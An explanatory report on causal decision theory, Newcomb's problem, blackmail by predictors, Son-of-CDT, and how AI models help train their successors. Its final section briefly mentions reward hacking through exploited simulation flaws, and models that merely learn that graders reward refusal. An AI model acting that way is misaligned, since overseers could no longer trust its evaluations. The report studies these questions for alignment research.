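# How a causal decision-maker would design its successor, and whether the successor escapes threats aimed at the designer

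## What is a causal decision-maker, and why would it want to replace itself?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* as the academic standard, and note that statisticians, economists and game theorists rely on it under other names. When other people can predict what a CDT agent will do, the best act by CDT's own standard is sometimes to stop using CDT, or to leave the decision to an agent that uses a different rule. This affects software more than people because, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory*, programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

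### How three theories evaluate an act

Decision theorists mostly agree on a formula. To find the expected utility of an act, take each possible outcome, multiply its utility by the probability that it comes about if the agent performs the act, and add up the results:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The agent should then perform the act with the highest total. The disagreement is over the word "if".

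Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act using ordinary conditional probability, P(outcome | act). An EDT agent chooses the act it would be best to learn it had taken. This counts every correlation between the act and the world, including those the act does not cause. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again. This evidence raises the conditional probability of heads on the next toss, even though the first toss has no influence on the second.

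A CDT agent evaluates an act only by its causal influence. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the agent draws a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. It sets the node for its own act to a chosen value, cuts the arrows leading into that node, and recalculates the probabilities of everything downstream, leaving all other probabilities unchanged. David Lewis, one of the philosophers who developed the theory, expressed the same idea without graphs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. His formula is EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present act. The agent holds the weights P(K) fixed whichever act it is considering.

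Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of newer proposals in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, keeps Pearl's method but applies it to a different node. The agent varies the output of the mathematical function it computes, and every accurate model of that function varies with it. Two working calculators given the same sum will agree however far apart they are, and the same is meant to hold for an agent and an accurate forecast of it. Updateless decision theory, also in this family, tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. No one has yet given a satisfactory general method for working out what would follow if a function had an output that it does not in fact have.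 Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as a technical gap, while their critics think the problem is more fundamental.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this. In this report, a predictor is anyone who acts on a forecast of what an agent will do, made from the agent's code, its record or a copy of it.

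| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If an EDT agent takes one box, that box is 99% likely to be full, so the agent expects $990,000. If it takes both, the box is 99% likely to be empty, so it expects $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box. A CDT agent starts with some probability p that the million is already there, and its choice doesn't change p. It values one box at p × $1,000,000 and both boxes at exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. So the CDT agent takes both, and because the predictor has usually predicted this, it usually gets $1,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory calculates the same two values as the EDT agent and takes one box. It reasons that if its own procedure had produced a different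 output, the predictor's model of it would have too.

EDT favors taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so conflicts of this type don't require 99% accuracy or a superhuman forecaster. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI system whose programmers understand it well enough to correctly guess, nine times in ten, whether it will cooperate with them.

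EDT and functional decision theory agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree in other cases. In an old example, a lesion gives people both a taste for smoking and a high risk of cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because abstaining prevents nothing. An agent using functional decision theory also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of the agent, which would have the lesion or not regardless of its decision. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the example badly confused when spelled out in full, but it shows the difference between a predictor that models the agent and a mere correlation.

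### A threat that rests on a forecast

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case they call counterfactual blackmail, in which the predictor would use his predictions to extort money rather than to award prizes, as Newcomb's predictor does. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who is honest and very good at predicting AI systems obtains its source code, which lets him predict it perfectly. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by wiring him $100 million within that day. He is highly averse to risk, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

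The researcher is a threatener, meaning a predictor who carries out or withholds a costly threat depending on whether he expects the target to pay. Suppose the target follows CDT and the virus is already out. Nothing the system does can undo the release, so it compares losing $100 million by paying with losing $150 million or more by refusing, and it pays. The researcher released the virus because he had predicted this reasoning. A system with a settled disposition to refuse would have lost nothing, because the researcher would have predicted its refusal from its code and not released the virus.

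So the CDT agent's problem is its exposure, meaning the losses a threatener can impose on an agent because he expects it to give in. Its calculation at the moment of payment is correct. EDT agents have the same exposure here. Yudkowsky and Soares analyze a close variant in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. They find that an EDT agent also pays, because it has already seen the threat when it chooses, and given the threat, paying is better news than refusing. A functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the threat, because it compares a procedure that pays (and attracts blackmail) with one that refuses (and mostly does not).

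A disposition to refuse can still lose money if the threatener mistakes refusers for payers. If the blackmailer in the variant makes this mistake with probability 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 that a payer loses every time. Above one mistake in a thousand, paying becomes cheaper. In the stock-market case, refusing remains cheaper at much higher error rates. The demand is $100 million and the damage is $150 million so, assuming payers always receive the threat, refusing costs more than paying only if the researcher mistakes refusers for payers more than two times in three.

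A CDT agent does not pay everyone who asks. Soares and Fallenstein pair their case with another, evidential blackmail, in which the researcher causes no harm. The system has a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and sends a letter asking for $100 million only if one of two things is true: there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it will not. An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying is proof that there is no scandal. A CDT agent keeps its money because paying has no effect on the scandal. On average, a system that would pay loses about $100.2 million, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. CDT is therefore a good defence against people who trade in bad news, but it is vulnerable to threats that payment really does avert.

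### Why the agent would pay to be bound

Suppose that before the researcher has the source code, the CDT agent is offered a device that would make it refuse all such demands. The agent evaluates installing the device, like any other act, by its effects, and one effect is to change what the researcher will find when he reads the code. If the device is installed, he will see that the agent would refuse, so he will do nothing; otherwise he will see that it would pay, and he will collect $100 million. The agent would therefore pay any price below $100 million for the device if it were certain that the researcher was coming, or any price below $10 million if it put the chance at one in ten.

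Newcomb's problem works the same way. A CDT agent that could bind itself to taking one box before the predictor made her forecast would raise its expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. But it would pay nothing for a device that stopped it from smoking in the lesion case, since the device wouldn't affect the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares point out this contrast. The agent wants to bind itself only when doing so can still causally influence the predictor.

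The agent therefore recommends one thing for itself and another for its replacement. Soares and Fallenstein write that CDT prescribes paying the blackmailer, and also "prescribes constructing agents which refuse." The agent's preference for money is the same before and after the virus, but the things its choice can influence have changed.

The missing property is called reflective stability. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent following it would not choose to replace it. The reference entry *reflective stability* says, a little more broadly, that an agent is stable in some regard if, given the choice of how to construct a successor or modify its own code, it will only construct one that thinks as it does in that regard. An agent can therefore be stable in its goals but unstable in its methods. In the entry's example, a machine that wants only paperclips will build only machines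 that want paperclips. A CDT agent that wants money will likewise tend to build a successor that wants money, but if it expects to deal with predictors, it won't want that successor to use CDT.

Threats are only one source of the instability. Soares and Fallenstein also consider a CDT agent that someone is about to copy and then set against its copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the agent doesn't change itself, both copies defect and get 1 each. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before the copying, the copy inherits the change and each gets 2, so CDT recommends the rewrite. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat it as a general condition of rationality that a decision theory should not recommend switching to another. They call this condition rather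 strict and observe that CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem.

### Whether this counts against the theory

Most defenders of CDT accept that agents who take one box end up richer, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their usual reply is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. On this view, an agent that takes one box gets rich because the predictor rewards agents of that type, but it still gives up $1,000 that it could have had. An agent that takes both boxes gets the most its situation offers, though the predictor has made that situation a poor one.

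The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same case about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a secret would ruin you, one payment of $1 would keep it hidden, and nobody will ever be able to blackmail you again, so refusing has no value as a signal. Schwarz thinks that of course you should pay. It may be true that a person who never pays would probably not have received the demand, but you have received it, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also finds the claim that functional decision theorists do better ambiguous. If two agents have already received the same demand, the one that follows CDT does better. The other does better only if one also counts how rarely it faces such a demand, and even then the result depends on the environment, since someone might decide to punish followers of functional decision theory.

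Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality by calling the problem fair, meaning that the predictor responds only to the act she expects and not to how the agent arrives at it. They say that a good theory should do well in fair problems. A predictor who paid people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet would instead be rewarding a way of deciding, and nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory because of her. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, and without one the argument is suggestive at best.

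We don't need to settle this to work out what a CDT agent would build, because the defence is compatible with wanting to be replaced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, but that taking one box is still irrational. Cultivating the disposition is an act with excellent effects. Yudkowsky and Soares report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that rational advice can change over time in this way. The two camps disagree about which choices to call "rational", but they agree about what a CDT agent will do if it has fair warning and the means to bind itself.

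Schwarz separates the question of which agent an engineer should build from the question of what an agent should do, and adds that the engineer need not abandon CDT to get an agent that refuses blackmail. The engineer could build a vengeful CDT agent, one that would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay him. Given that agent's goals, refusing has the best effects, and a blackmailer who reads its code will leave it alone. A replacement can therefore have different goals from the original while keeping the same decision rule. One drawback, which Schwarz does not dwell on, is that a designer that cares only about money would be handing its affairs to an agent that also cares about revenge, and that might pursue revenge even when doing so deters nobody.

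### Binding, rewriting and building

An agent that wants to replace itself has several ways to do so. It can bind its future acts, for instance by placing its money with a trustee who has orders never to pay a blackmailer. The agent still uses CDT but can no longer pay. Yudkowsky and Soares object that such arrangements take foresight and resources, and that an agent has to make a new one for each kind of problem it can foresee. The agent can instead rewrite its own code, which changes how it will choose in every later situation, foreseen or not. It then follows a new decision rule but keeps its property and its past, and anyone who copied the old code still has the copy.

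It can instead build another agent. The designer is the agent that chooses, wholly or partly, what a later agent will be like. The successor is a separate, later agent whose dispositions the designer has shaped and which acts for the designer's goals. The designer may well continue to exist, still following CDT and still open to threats itself. The successor has its own code, which may or may not resemble the designer's, and a threatener might study either agent before deciding whom to threaten.

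CDT treats all of these as acts with effects and evaluates them by the same formula. Theorists have mostly studied the rewriting of code. *seeking collaborators*, a research proposal on when one agent will preserve its properties in another, notes that people usually imagine the predecessor and successor as a single agent at different times. Demski and colleagues allow for two separate agents, and think this gives their theorems a wider use.

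Soares and Fallenstein found that a CDT agent that rewrites itself resists threats that arise later but still gives in to a threatener who works from its original source code, a case they call retro blackmail. Son-of-CDT is the nickname for the agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into or build, given a free choice, and by their argument it remains partly open to threats. This leaves two questions about a CDT agent that builds a separate successor instead of rewriting itself. Does the same limit apply when the successor has its own code? And does the successor share the designer's vulnerability if a threatener knows the designer well but knows almost nothing about the successor?

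## Why does self-modification leave earlier threats in place?

A CDT agent modifies itself only for what the modification will cause, so it sees no benefit in preparing for a prediction that the modification cannot influence, however accurate that prediction is. This creates a cutoff between the predictions and commitments that the modification can causally influence and those it cannot. The agent will modify itself to do well against predictors whom the modification can influence, but will keep behaving as CDT recommends toward all others.

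### Two chances to change before facing a copy

Soares and Fallenstein show how the cutoff arises by adding a timetable to the case of the agent that has to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy:

- At t=1, the agent has a chance to rewrite its own code.
- At t=2, someone copies it.
- At t=3, the agent and the copy each have a chance to rewrite their code.
- At t=4, they play the game once, without communicating.

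The agent's payoffs are as follows, and the copy's are the mirror image.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

At t=1 only one program exists, and the copy will include any change the agent makes to it. As before, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because this raises its payoff from 1 to 2. It would give up any amount of payoff below 1 to be able to do so.

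Suppose the agent misses that chance. At t=3 there are two programs, identical in every line, and each is considering the same rewrite. The agent gives some probability p to the copy's cooperating. It holds p fixed, because nothing it does to its own code can now alter the code of the copy. Its two options are then worth:

Cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

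Defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever p is, so the agent calculates that becoming a cooperator would lower its payoff by 1, and it declines the rewrite. The copy makes the same calculation, and they get 1 each. Since the programs are identical and deterministic, neither could have changed without the other. But this connection is logical, not causal, so a CDT agent ignores it.

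The agent has the same preferences at t=3 as at t=1, but its causal counterfactual has changed. This is the imagined course of events that CDT uses to evaluate an act. To construct one, the agent changes the act, holds fixed everything the act cannot influence, and works out what follows. The copying is still to come at t=1, so the act can influence it, but by t=3 it is in the past and the agent holds it fixed. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of constructing counterfactuals its "optimization target", and they say that a CDT agent's target drifts over time.

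Because of this drift, a mere plan to cooperate, made at t=1, would be worthless. An agent that still followed CDT at t=3 would use its second chance to cancel the plan. Arbital's explainer *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes the same reversal in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent might pay an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. Once the prediction is made, the same agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away. To keep what it gains at t=1, the agent has to change how it will make all its later choices, including choices about further changes to itself.

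### What the agent would become

Soares and Fallenstein generalize from this case. At any time t, CDT recommends that an agent turn itself into one that will forever do whatever would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t. The resulting agent, Son-of-CDT, in effect has an optimization target that can't drift any further.

In a new situation, Son-of-CDT chooses the response that would have had the best effects if the original agent had installed it at t, rather than the act with the best effects from now on. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's code after t and fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem accordingly. Installing a disposition to take one box would have led her to put the million in, so Son-of-CDT takes one box. If a researcher reads the new code and considers ordinary blackmail, installing a disposition to refuse would have deterred him, so Son-of-CDT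 refuses. According to Arbital, the original agent doesn't need to know which problems of this kind it will meet, because the new rule covers them all.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent of this type would score highly in all Newcomblike problems that begin after t but would continue to do badly in those that began before t. (In a Newcomblike problem, other parties' behavior is connected to the agent's choice by something other than the choice's effects, usually a prediction.) They think the earlier problems may matter a great deal, even if there are few of them, because anyone who has the agent's original source code can place the agent in a problem that began in its causal past.

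### A researcher who already has the original code

Their demonstration is retro blackmail, a variant of the stock-market case with the same virus and the same stakes: a payment of $100 million, or damage of $150 million to each side. The events come in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, has a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands.
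3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent will have installed the patch, and so whether it will pay. He releases the virus only if he is confident that it will.
4. If he has released the virus, the agent either pays or suffers the damage.

An agent whose original code leads it to install the patch keeps all its money. The researcher can deduce from the code that the agent will protect itself, so he leaves it alone. But a CDT agent declines the patch.

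Soares and Fallenstein explain the agent's reasoning. The researcher's decision depends on what an instance of the original code would do, and the agent's own choice does not control that instance. If the instance would install the patch, no demand will come, and the patch makes no difference. If the instance would decline, the demand will come whatever the agent does, and paying will be cheaper than refusing, so the agent is better off without the patch. Since the patch never helps and sometimes hurts, the agent does not install it.

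| | Researcher's model installs the patch | Researcher's model declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | No demand: loses nothing | Refuses the demand: loses $150 million |
| Agent declines the patch | No demand: loses nothing | Pays the demand: loses $100 million |

The agent compares the two entries within each column, and declining is never worse. But if the researcher predicts perfectly, only two of the four outcomes can happen. Either the agent and the model both install the patch and the agent loses nothing, or they both decline and it loses $100 million. The CDT agent never compares these two outcomes, because it treats the model's choice as independent of its own.

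In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein add that a CDT agent that knew it was about to face retro blackmail might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the patch. They don't show the arithmetic, but it follows from the right-hand column. If the demand comes, an agent with the patch loses $150 million and an agent without it loses $100 million, so having the patch costs $50 million. The agent multiplies this by the probability it assigns to the model declining the patch. At a probability of one half, it would pay anything under $25 million to stay unpatched. Soares and Fallenstein say the probability could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. The agent would then pay anything under $50 million, which in whole millions means at most $49 million. If it paid that and then met the demand, it would lose $149 million. It would think it had saved $1 million by avoiding the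 patch, although an agent disposed to install the patch would have lost nothing. Experience wouldn't correct the agent, because it expected the model to decline the patch and the model did.

Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent would turn down the patch even if it were offered before the researcher had the code, as long as the code he was going to obtain was the original version. No modification can change what the agent's first version was like. An agent that modifies itself early in its life leaves fewer unmodified versions behind, but it always leaves at least one.

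More foresight or a better means of committing itself would not solve the agent's problem. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that chooses whole policies in advance, and so acts as it would have bound itself to act. This version refuses ordinary blackmail without a patch, but it still pays in retro blackmail because it treats the researcher's model as independent of its choice. Updateless decision theory also chooses policies, but it drops the assumption of independence. In the formal version that Soares and Fallenstein apply to this case, the procedure ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst (no loss, a loss of 100, a loss of 150) and looks for a policy that provably leads to the best one. It finds no proof that paying leads to no loss, since an agent that pays attracts the demand. It finds a proof that refusing leads to no loss, since the researcher's model would refuse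 as well. It therefore refuses, even if it has no chance to modify itself. This version is a definition rather than a usable program, because it needs an oracle that can determine whether a proof exists.

A defender of CDT can reply that the agent may itself be the researcher's model. If the researcher makes his forecast by running a detailed simulation, the simulated agent will also believe that it is the real one. An agent that accepts this has to allow for some chance that it is the simulation, in which case installing the patch causes the researcher to hold back. Suppose that it cares about the real agent's money and is sure that its counterpart will decline the patch. With the figures above, a CDT agent does better to install the patch if it thinks the chance that it is the simulation is more than one in three. This reply doesn't apply if the researcher reasons about the code in general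 terms, without running a simulation that could believe it is the real agent. So retro blackmail works against a CDT agent that knows it is not the researcher's model, and Soares and Fallenstein's case assumes such an agent.

### Why clock time is the wrong test

Online discussions of Son-of-CDT often describe the cutoff as a time of day. In Arbital's version, an agent starts out using CDT, gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m., and will face Newcomb's problem at 9 a.m. At 7 a.m., the agent wants its later self to take one box if the predictor will use a scan of it from 8 a.m., but both boxes if she will use a scan from 6 a.m. The predictor is equally well informed in both cases, because she can tell from the earlier scan that the agent will modify itself and what it will become. The only difference is whether the agent at 7 a.m. can influence what the scan contains.

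The same applies to copies. After modifying itself, the agent will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a selfish clone made after 7 a.m., but defect against one made before. It defects against the older clone even though that clone also rewrites itself into exactly the same kind of agent. Arbital sums up Son-of-CDT as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am".

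A CDT agent would include the exception for old scans, even though the predictor with the 6 a.m. scan will know whether the new code contains it and will reward an agent whose code does not with $1,000,000. The scan already exists at 7 a.m., so the agent gives the same probability p to the scan's leading the predictor to fill the box, whatever code it writes. It expects p × $1,000,000 without the exception and $1,000 more with it. An agent that left out the exception because it reasoned that the predictor must have foreseen its choice would already have stopped using CDT.

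The 7 a.m. formulation is easy to remember, but it isn't quite right, and some versions are further off than others. *Decision Theories*, a primer written for the discussion forum LessWrong, states that an agent that starts out with CDT and modifies itself will afterwards care only about decisions that other agents make after the modification. But the predictor with the 6 a.m. scan fills her boxes at 9 a.m., two hours after the modification, and Son-of-CDT still takes both. Arbital avoids this mistake by dating the predictor's information instead of her decision. Even so, a date is only a rough guide. What counts is whether the prediction causally depends on the modification, and this can differ from what the clock suggests in either direction:

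- A researcher might find a backup of the agent's original code a year after the modification. He has learned about the agent after the cutoff time, but nothing in the backup depends on the modification, so Son-of-CDT pays him.
- Another researcher might have held the original code since before the modification but look at the agent's current code before he acts. His final forecast does depend on the modification, so Son-of-CDT refuses to pay him.
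- A predictor who is so far away that no signal from the modification could have reached her might act an hour after it. She acts later than the cutoff time, but the modification cannot have influenced her.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* says that Son-of-CDT acts as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. Suppose one forecaster reads the agent's new code and concludes that it will refuse a certain kind of demand. Another uses a snapshot from just before the modification to predict, with equal accuracy, everything the agent will do afterwards. Son-of-CDT will treat the two forecasters differently, although neither knows more about its behavior than the other.

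To separate threateners in this way, the agent must also judge whether the sender of a demand used its old code or its new code, and it may not have the information to do so. Suppose that it cannot tell, and that the only patch available makes it refuse everyone. In retro blackmail, let r be the chance that the researcher will look at the current code before he decides, and suppose the agent is sure that a model run from the old code would decline the patch. The agent expects to lose (1 − r) × $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so the patch is better when r is above one in three. A CDT agent with only crude tools might well install a general refusal, which would cover old threats too. The cutoff between old and new threats describes what a CDT agent would choose if it could write any exceptions it liked and recognize when they applied.

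### What a binding contract is worth

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, work through an example in which timing matters only because of what the agent can still influence. They study agents that act repeatedly in an environment that contains information about them. In their formula, a CDT agent estimates the chance of an outcome by averaging over the possible hidden states of the world, written s:

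P(outcome | do(act)) = Σ P(s | history) × P(outcome | s, history, act)

"Do(act)" means that the agent sets the act from outside, as in Pearl's method. The hidden state s covers facts that the agent cannot observe directly and its acts cannot change, such as what a predictor has already concluded about it. The weight on each hidden state depends on the agent's history so far, but not on the act it is now considering. An EDT agent would instead use P(s | history, act), treating its own act as evidence about the hidden state. The causal formula already contains the cutoff, because the agent's decision cannot change anything in s.

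In their variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first sign a contract for a fee of $300,000. The contract makes it pay a penalty of $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. The penalty is larger than the $1,000 in the clear box, so an agent that has signed will prefer to take one box. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent starts out thinking the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty, and that the predictor will fill it if the agent signs. A CDT agent then assigns these values to its four possible plans:

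| Plan | Value to a CDT agent |
|---|---|
| Sign, then take one box | $700,000 |
| Sign, then take both boxes | $699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | $500,000 |
| Don't sign, take both boxes | $501,000 |

The agent signs and takes one box. Signing secures the $1,000,000, which leaves $700,000 after the fee. Without the contract, the agent expects $500,000 from the opaque box plus the $1,000.

Everitt and colleagues say that a CDT agent signs the contract only before the prediction is made, when signing might influence the predictor. Under the same assumptions, if the prediction has already been made, the opaque box is worth $500,000 to the agent on average, whether or not it signs. Signing and taking one box would be worth $200,000 after the fee, against $501,000 for refusing the contract and taking both, so the agent would not sign at any fee. An EDT agent never needs the contract because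 it expects to take one box anyway. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, it values that plan at $990,000 without the fee.

Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that one should commit, before the prediction, to taking one box. The commitment he has in mind would leave the later self nothing to decide, so it would carry out the plan like an automaton. The contract is a weaker commitment, because an agent that has signed it still makes a choice at the end, although the penalty makes that choice predictable.

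Everitt and colleagues also prove that planning further ahead does not move the cutoff. An EDT agent can reach different conclusions about the hidden state depending on whether it treats only its next act or its whole future policy as evidence. A CDT agent doesn't treat any of its planned acts as evidence, so evaluating a complete plan for the rest of its life gives it no advantage against an earlier prediction.

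Their analysis also exposes a weakness in the idea of a sharp cutoff. CDT's recommendations depend on which uncertainties the modeler places in the hidden state and which the modeler treats as later chance events. Two models can assign identical probabilities to everything the agent does and observes, yet lead a CDT agent to different choices. Everitt and colleagues say that how to draw this boundary in general is an open question. The $49 million figure in Soares and Fallenstein's footnote also depends on the choice of model, since it assumes one way of drawing the causal graph. In clear cases, such as a stolen copy of the original code, this choice makes little practical difference. But when a predictor combines old records with recent observation, two reasonable models might put the cutoff in different places.

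### Whether the agent can be left to repair itself

Soares and Fallenstein introduced retro blackmail to answer an objection to their own research. The objection is that programmers don't need to solve the problem of flawed decision theories first, because an intelligent system that loses money through such a flaw has every reason to fix it.

Soares and Fallenstein grant that a CDT agent able to modify itself would remove much of its bad behavior. But it would judge each proposed improvement by its existing standard, so it has an incentive to get better at hitting its current optimization target and no incentive to replace that target. By CDT's standard, a patch against retro blackmail has only drawbacks, so the agent resists the change that would protect it. They find a similar instability in EDT. They conclude that giving a system the right preferences is not enough, and that its designers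 must also ensure it decides by a satisfactory method.

An agent that becomes Son-of-CDT remains vulnerable to earlier threats even if it can modify itself again. It evaluates every later modification from the standpoint of the moment when it first rewrote itself, and from there a prediction made earlier always looks unchangeable. Soares and Fallenstein say that CDT recommends neither a patch for this weakness nor any decision procedure that would later accept one.

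The argument is informal, consisting of a general statement about what CDT recommends and a worked example with a perfect predictor, an honest threatener and an agent that can rewrite itself at will. This is enough to refute the claim that a CDT agent would always arrive at a satisfactory decision theory by itself. It doesn't establish how much a real system would lose, which depends on who holds its old code, how well they can predict from it, and whether they also check what the system has become.

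Soares and Fallenstein also consider what to do if nobody finds a satisfactory theory in time. Programmers might build a system that works out which decision theory people would want if they had longer to think, and then adopts it. The system would then choose its theory by a human standard instead of its own. But the programmers would have to trust it to do this with its initial decision procedure, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that decision theory is currently understood well enough even for that.

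## How do AI systems take part in making their successors?

The agent in Soares and Fallenstein's argument can rewrite itself at will and gets exactly the code it chose. No developer has reported an AI system with that power over itself or over a later system. AI systems do a large and growing share of the work of building new models, but people set the goals and decide what to release. A present-day model is therefore at most a partial designer of its successor, contributing alongside many people and other AI agents through a training process whose results it can't dictate.

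### Rewriting a program and training a model

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. This is close to the agent that Soares and Fallenstein consider, since it knows its own code, chooses the change itself and gets exactly the change it chose. But useful proofs of this kind are extremely hard to find for a program acting in a complicated world, so the design has had little practical use.

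The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests its changes instead of proving that they will help. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits that program, tries the new version on coding problems, and saves promising versions to build on later. The system can change how it uses the model, for instance by adding a step to check its work, but the model itself stays fixed, including the dispositions it acquired in training.

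Those dispositions come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to other text. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the model is good at predicting a very large body of text. Developers then train the model further on selected examples of good behavior and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure makes highly scored responses more likely. To make a model refuse blackmail, developers have to train that disposition in and then test whether the training worked, because the weights contain no line for it, as an ordinary program might.

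Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had not reached that point by June 2026, according to its paper *When AI builds itself*. At that time, Claude took part in many separate stages of developing its successors. Each stage gives a model a different kind of influence over the next one.

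### Data, grades and practice tasks

The most direct way for a model to make its successor refuse blackmail would be to write or select some of the successor's training text.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far a model can get this way. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior at once, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and seeking power, in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 (158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks). The early version had received some initial training in good behavior but not most of Anthropic's usual program. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. Chen and colleagues measured the results with Petri, an automated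 audit that puts a model through simulated situations designed to bring out misbehavior.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets, and brought the early version's score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after its full training. So a model can considerably affect a more capable one with very little data, at least on behavior that someone has chosen to measure.

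Data has less influence on what the later model does in situations unlike the examples. In their other experiments, Chen and colleagues found that improvements on a single benchmark did not generalize, so they used three to five benchmarks for each type of failure. Correcting one failure can also worsen another. In the Opus experiment, they rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten behaviors, made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests. They did not check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A few thousand examples of refusing blackmail might well make refusal more common in similar cases, but the model that wrote them couldn't be sure that the disposition would extend to unfamiliar threats or persist after later training.

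A model that filters its successor's training data has a weaker kind of influence over it. If the model removed every story in which someone pays a blackmailer, the successor would have fewer examples of paying to imitate. But the successor might still work out that paying is better than suffering the damage, which is the reasoning that makes a CDT agent vulnerable to blackmail.

A model can also grade a later model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the grades determine which responses become more likely, so a grader that scored refusals higher could make them more common. But grading can only strengthen responses that the later model already produces at least occasionally, and the grader can only judge what it is shown. Two models that both refuse a simulated blackmailer would get the same grade, even if one has a settled disposition to refuse and the other has learned that graders reward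 refusal.

A designer can also influence its successor by building reinforcement-learning environments, which determine what the successor practices. Each environment consists of tasks, the tools for attempting them, and a rule for awarding points. A designer could simulate a series of blackmailers who study the model's record before choosing whether to threaten it, and award points for the money the model has left at the end. This would favor building a reputation for refusing over choosing the best response to each demand in isolation. But training would also favor any other strategy that earned points, such as exploiting a mistake in the simulation. Exploiting such a mistake would be reward hacking, one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues tried to correct. They describe it as exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

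### Code, training methods and the choice among candidates

AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Much of this code has little effect on what later models will be like.

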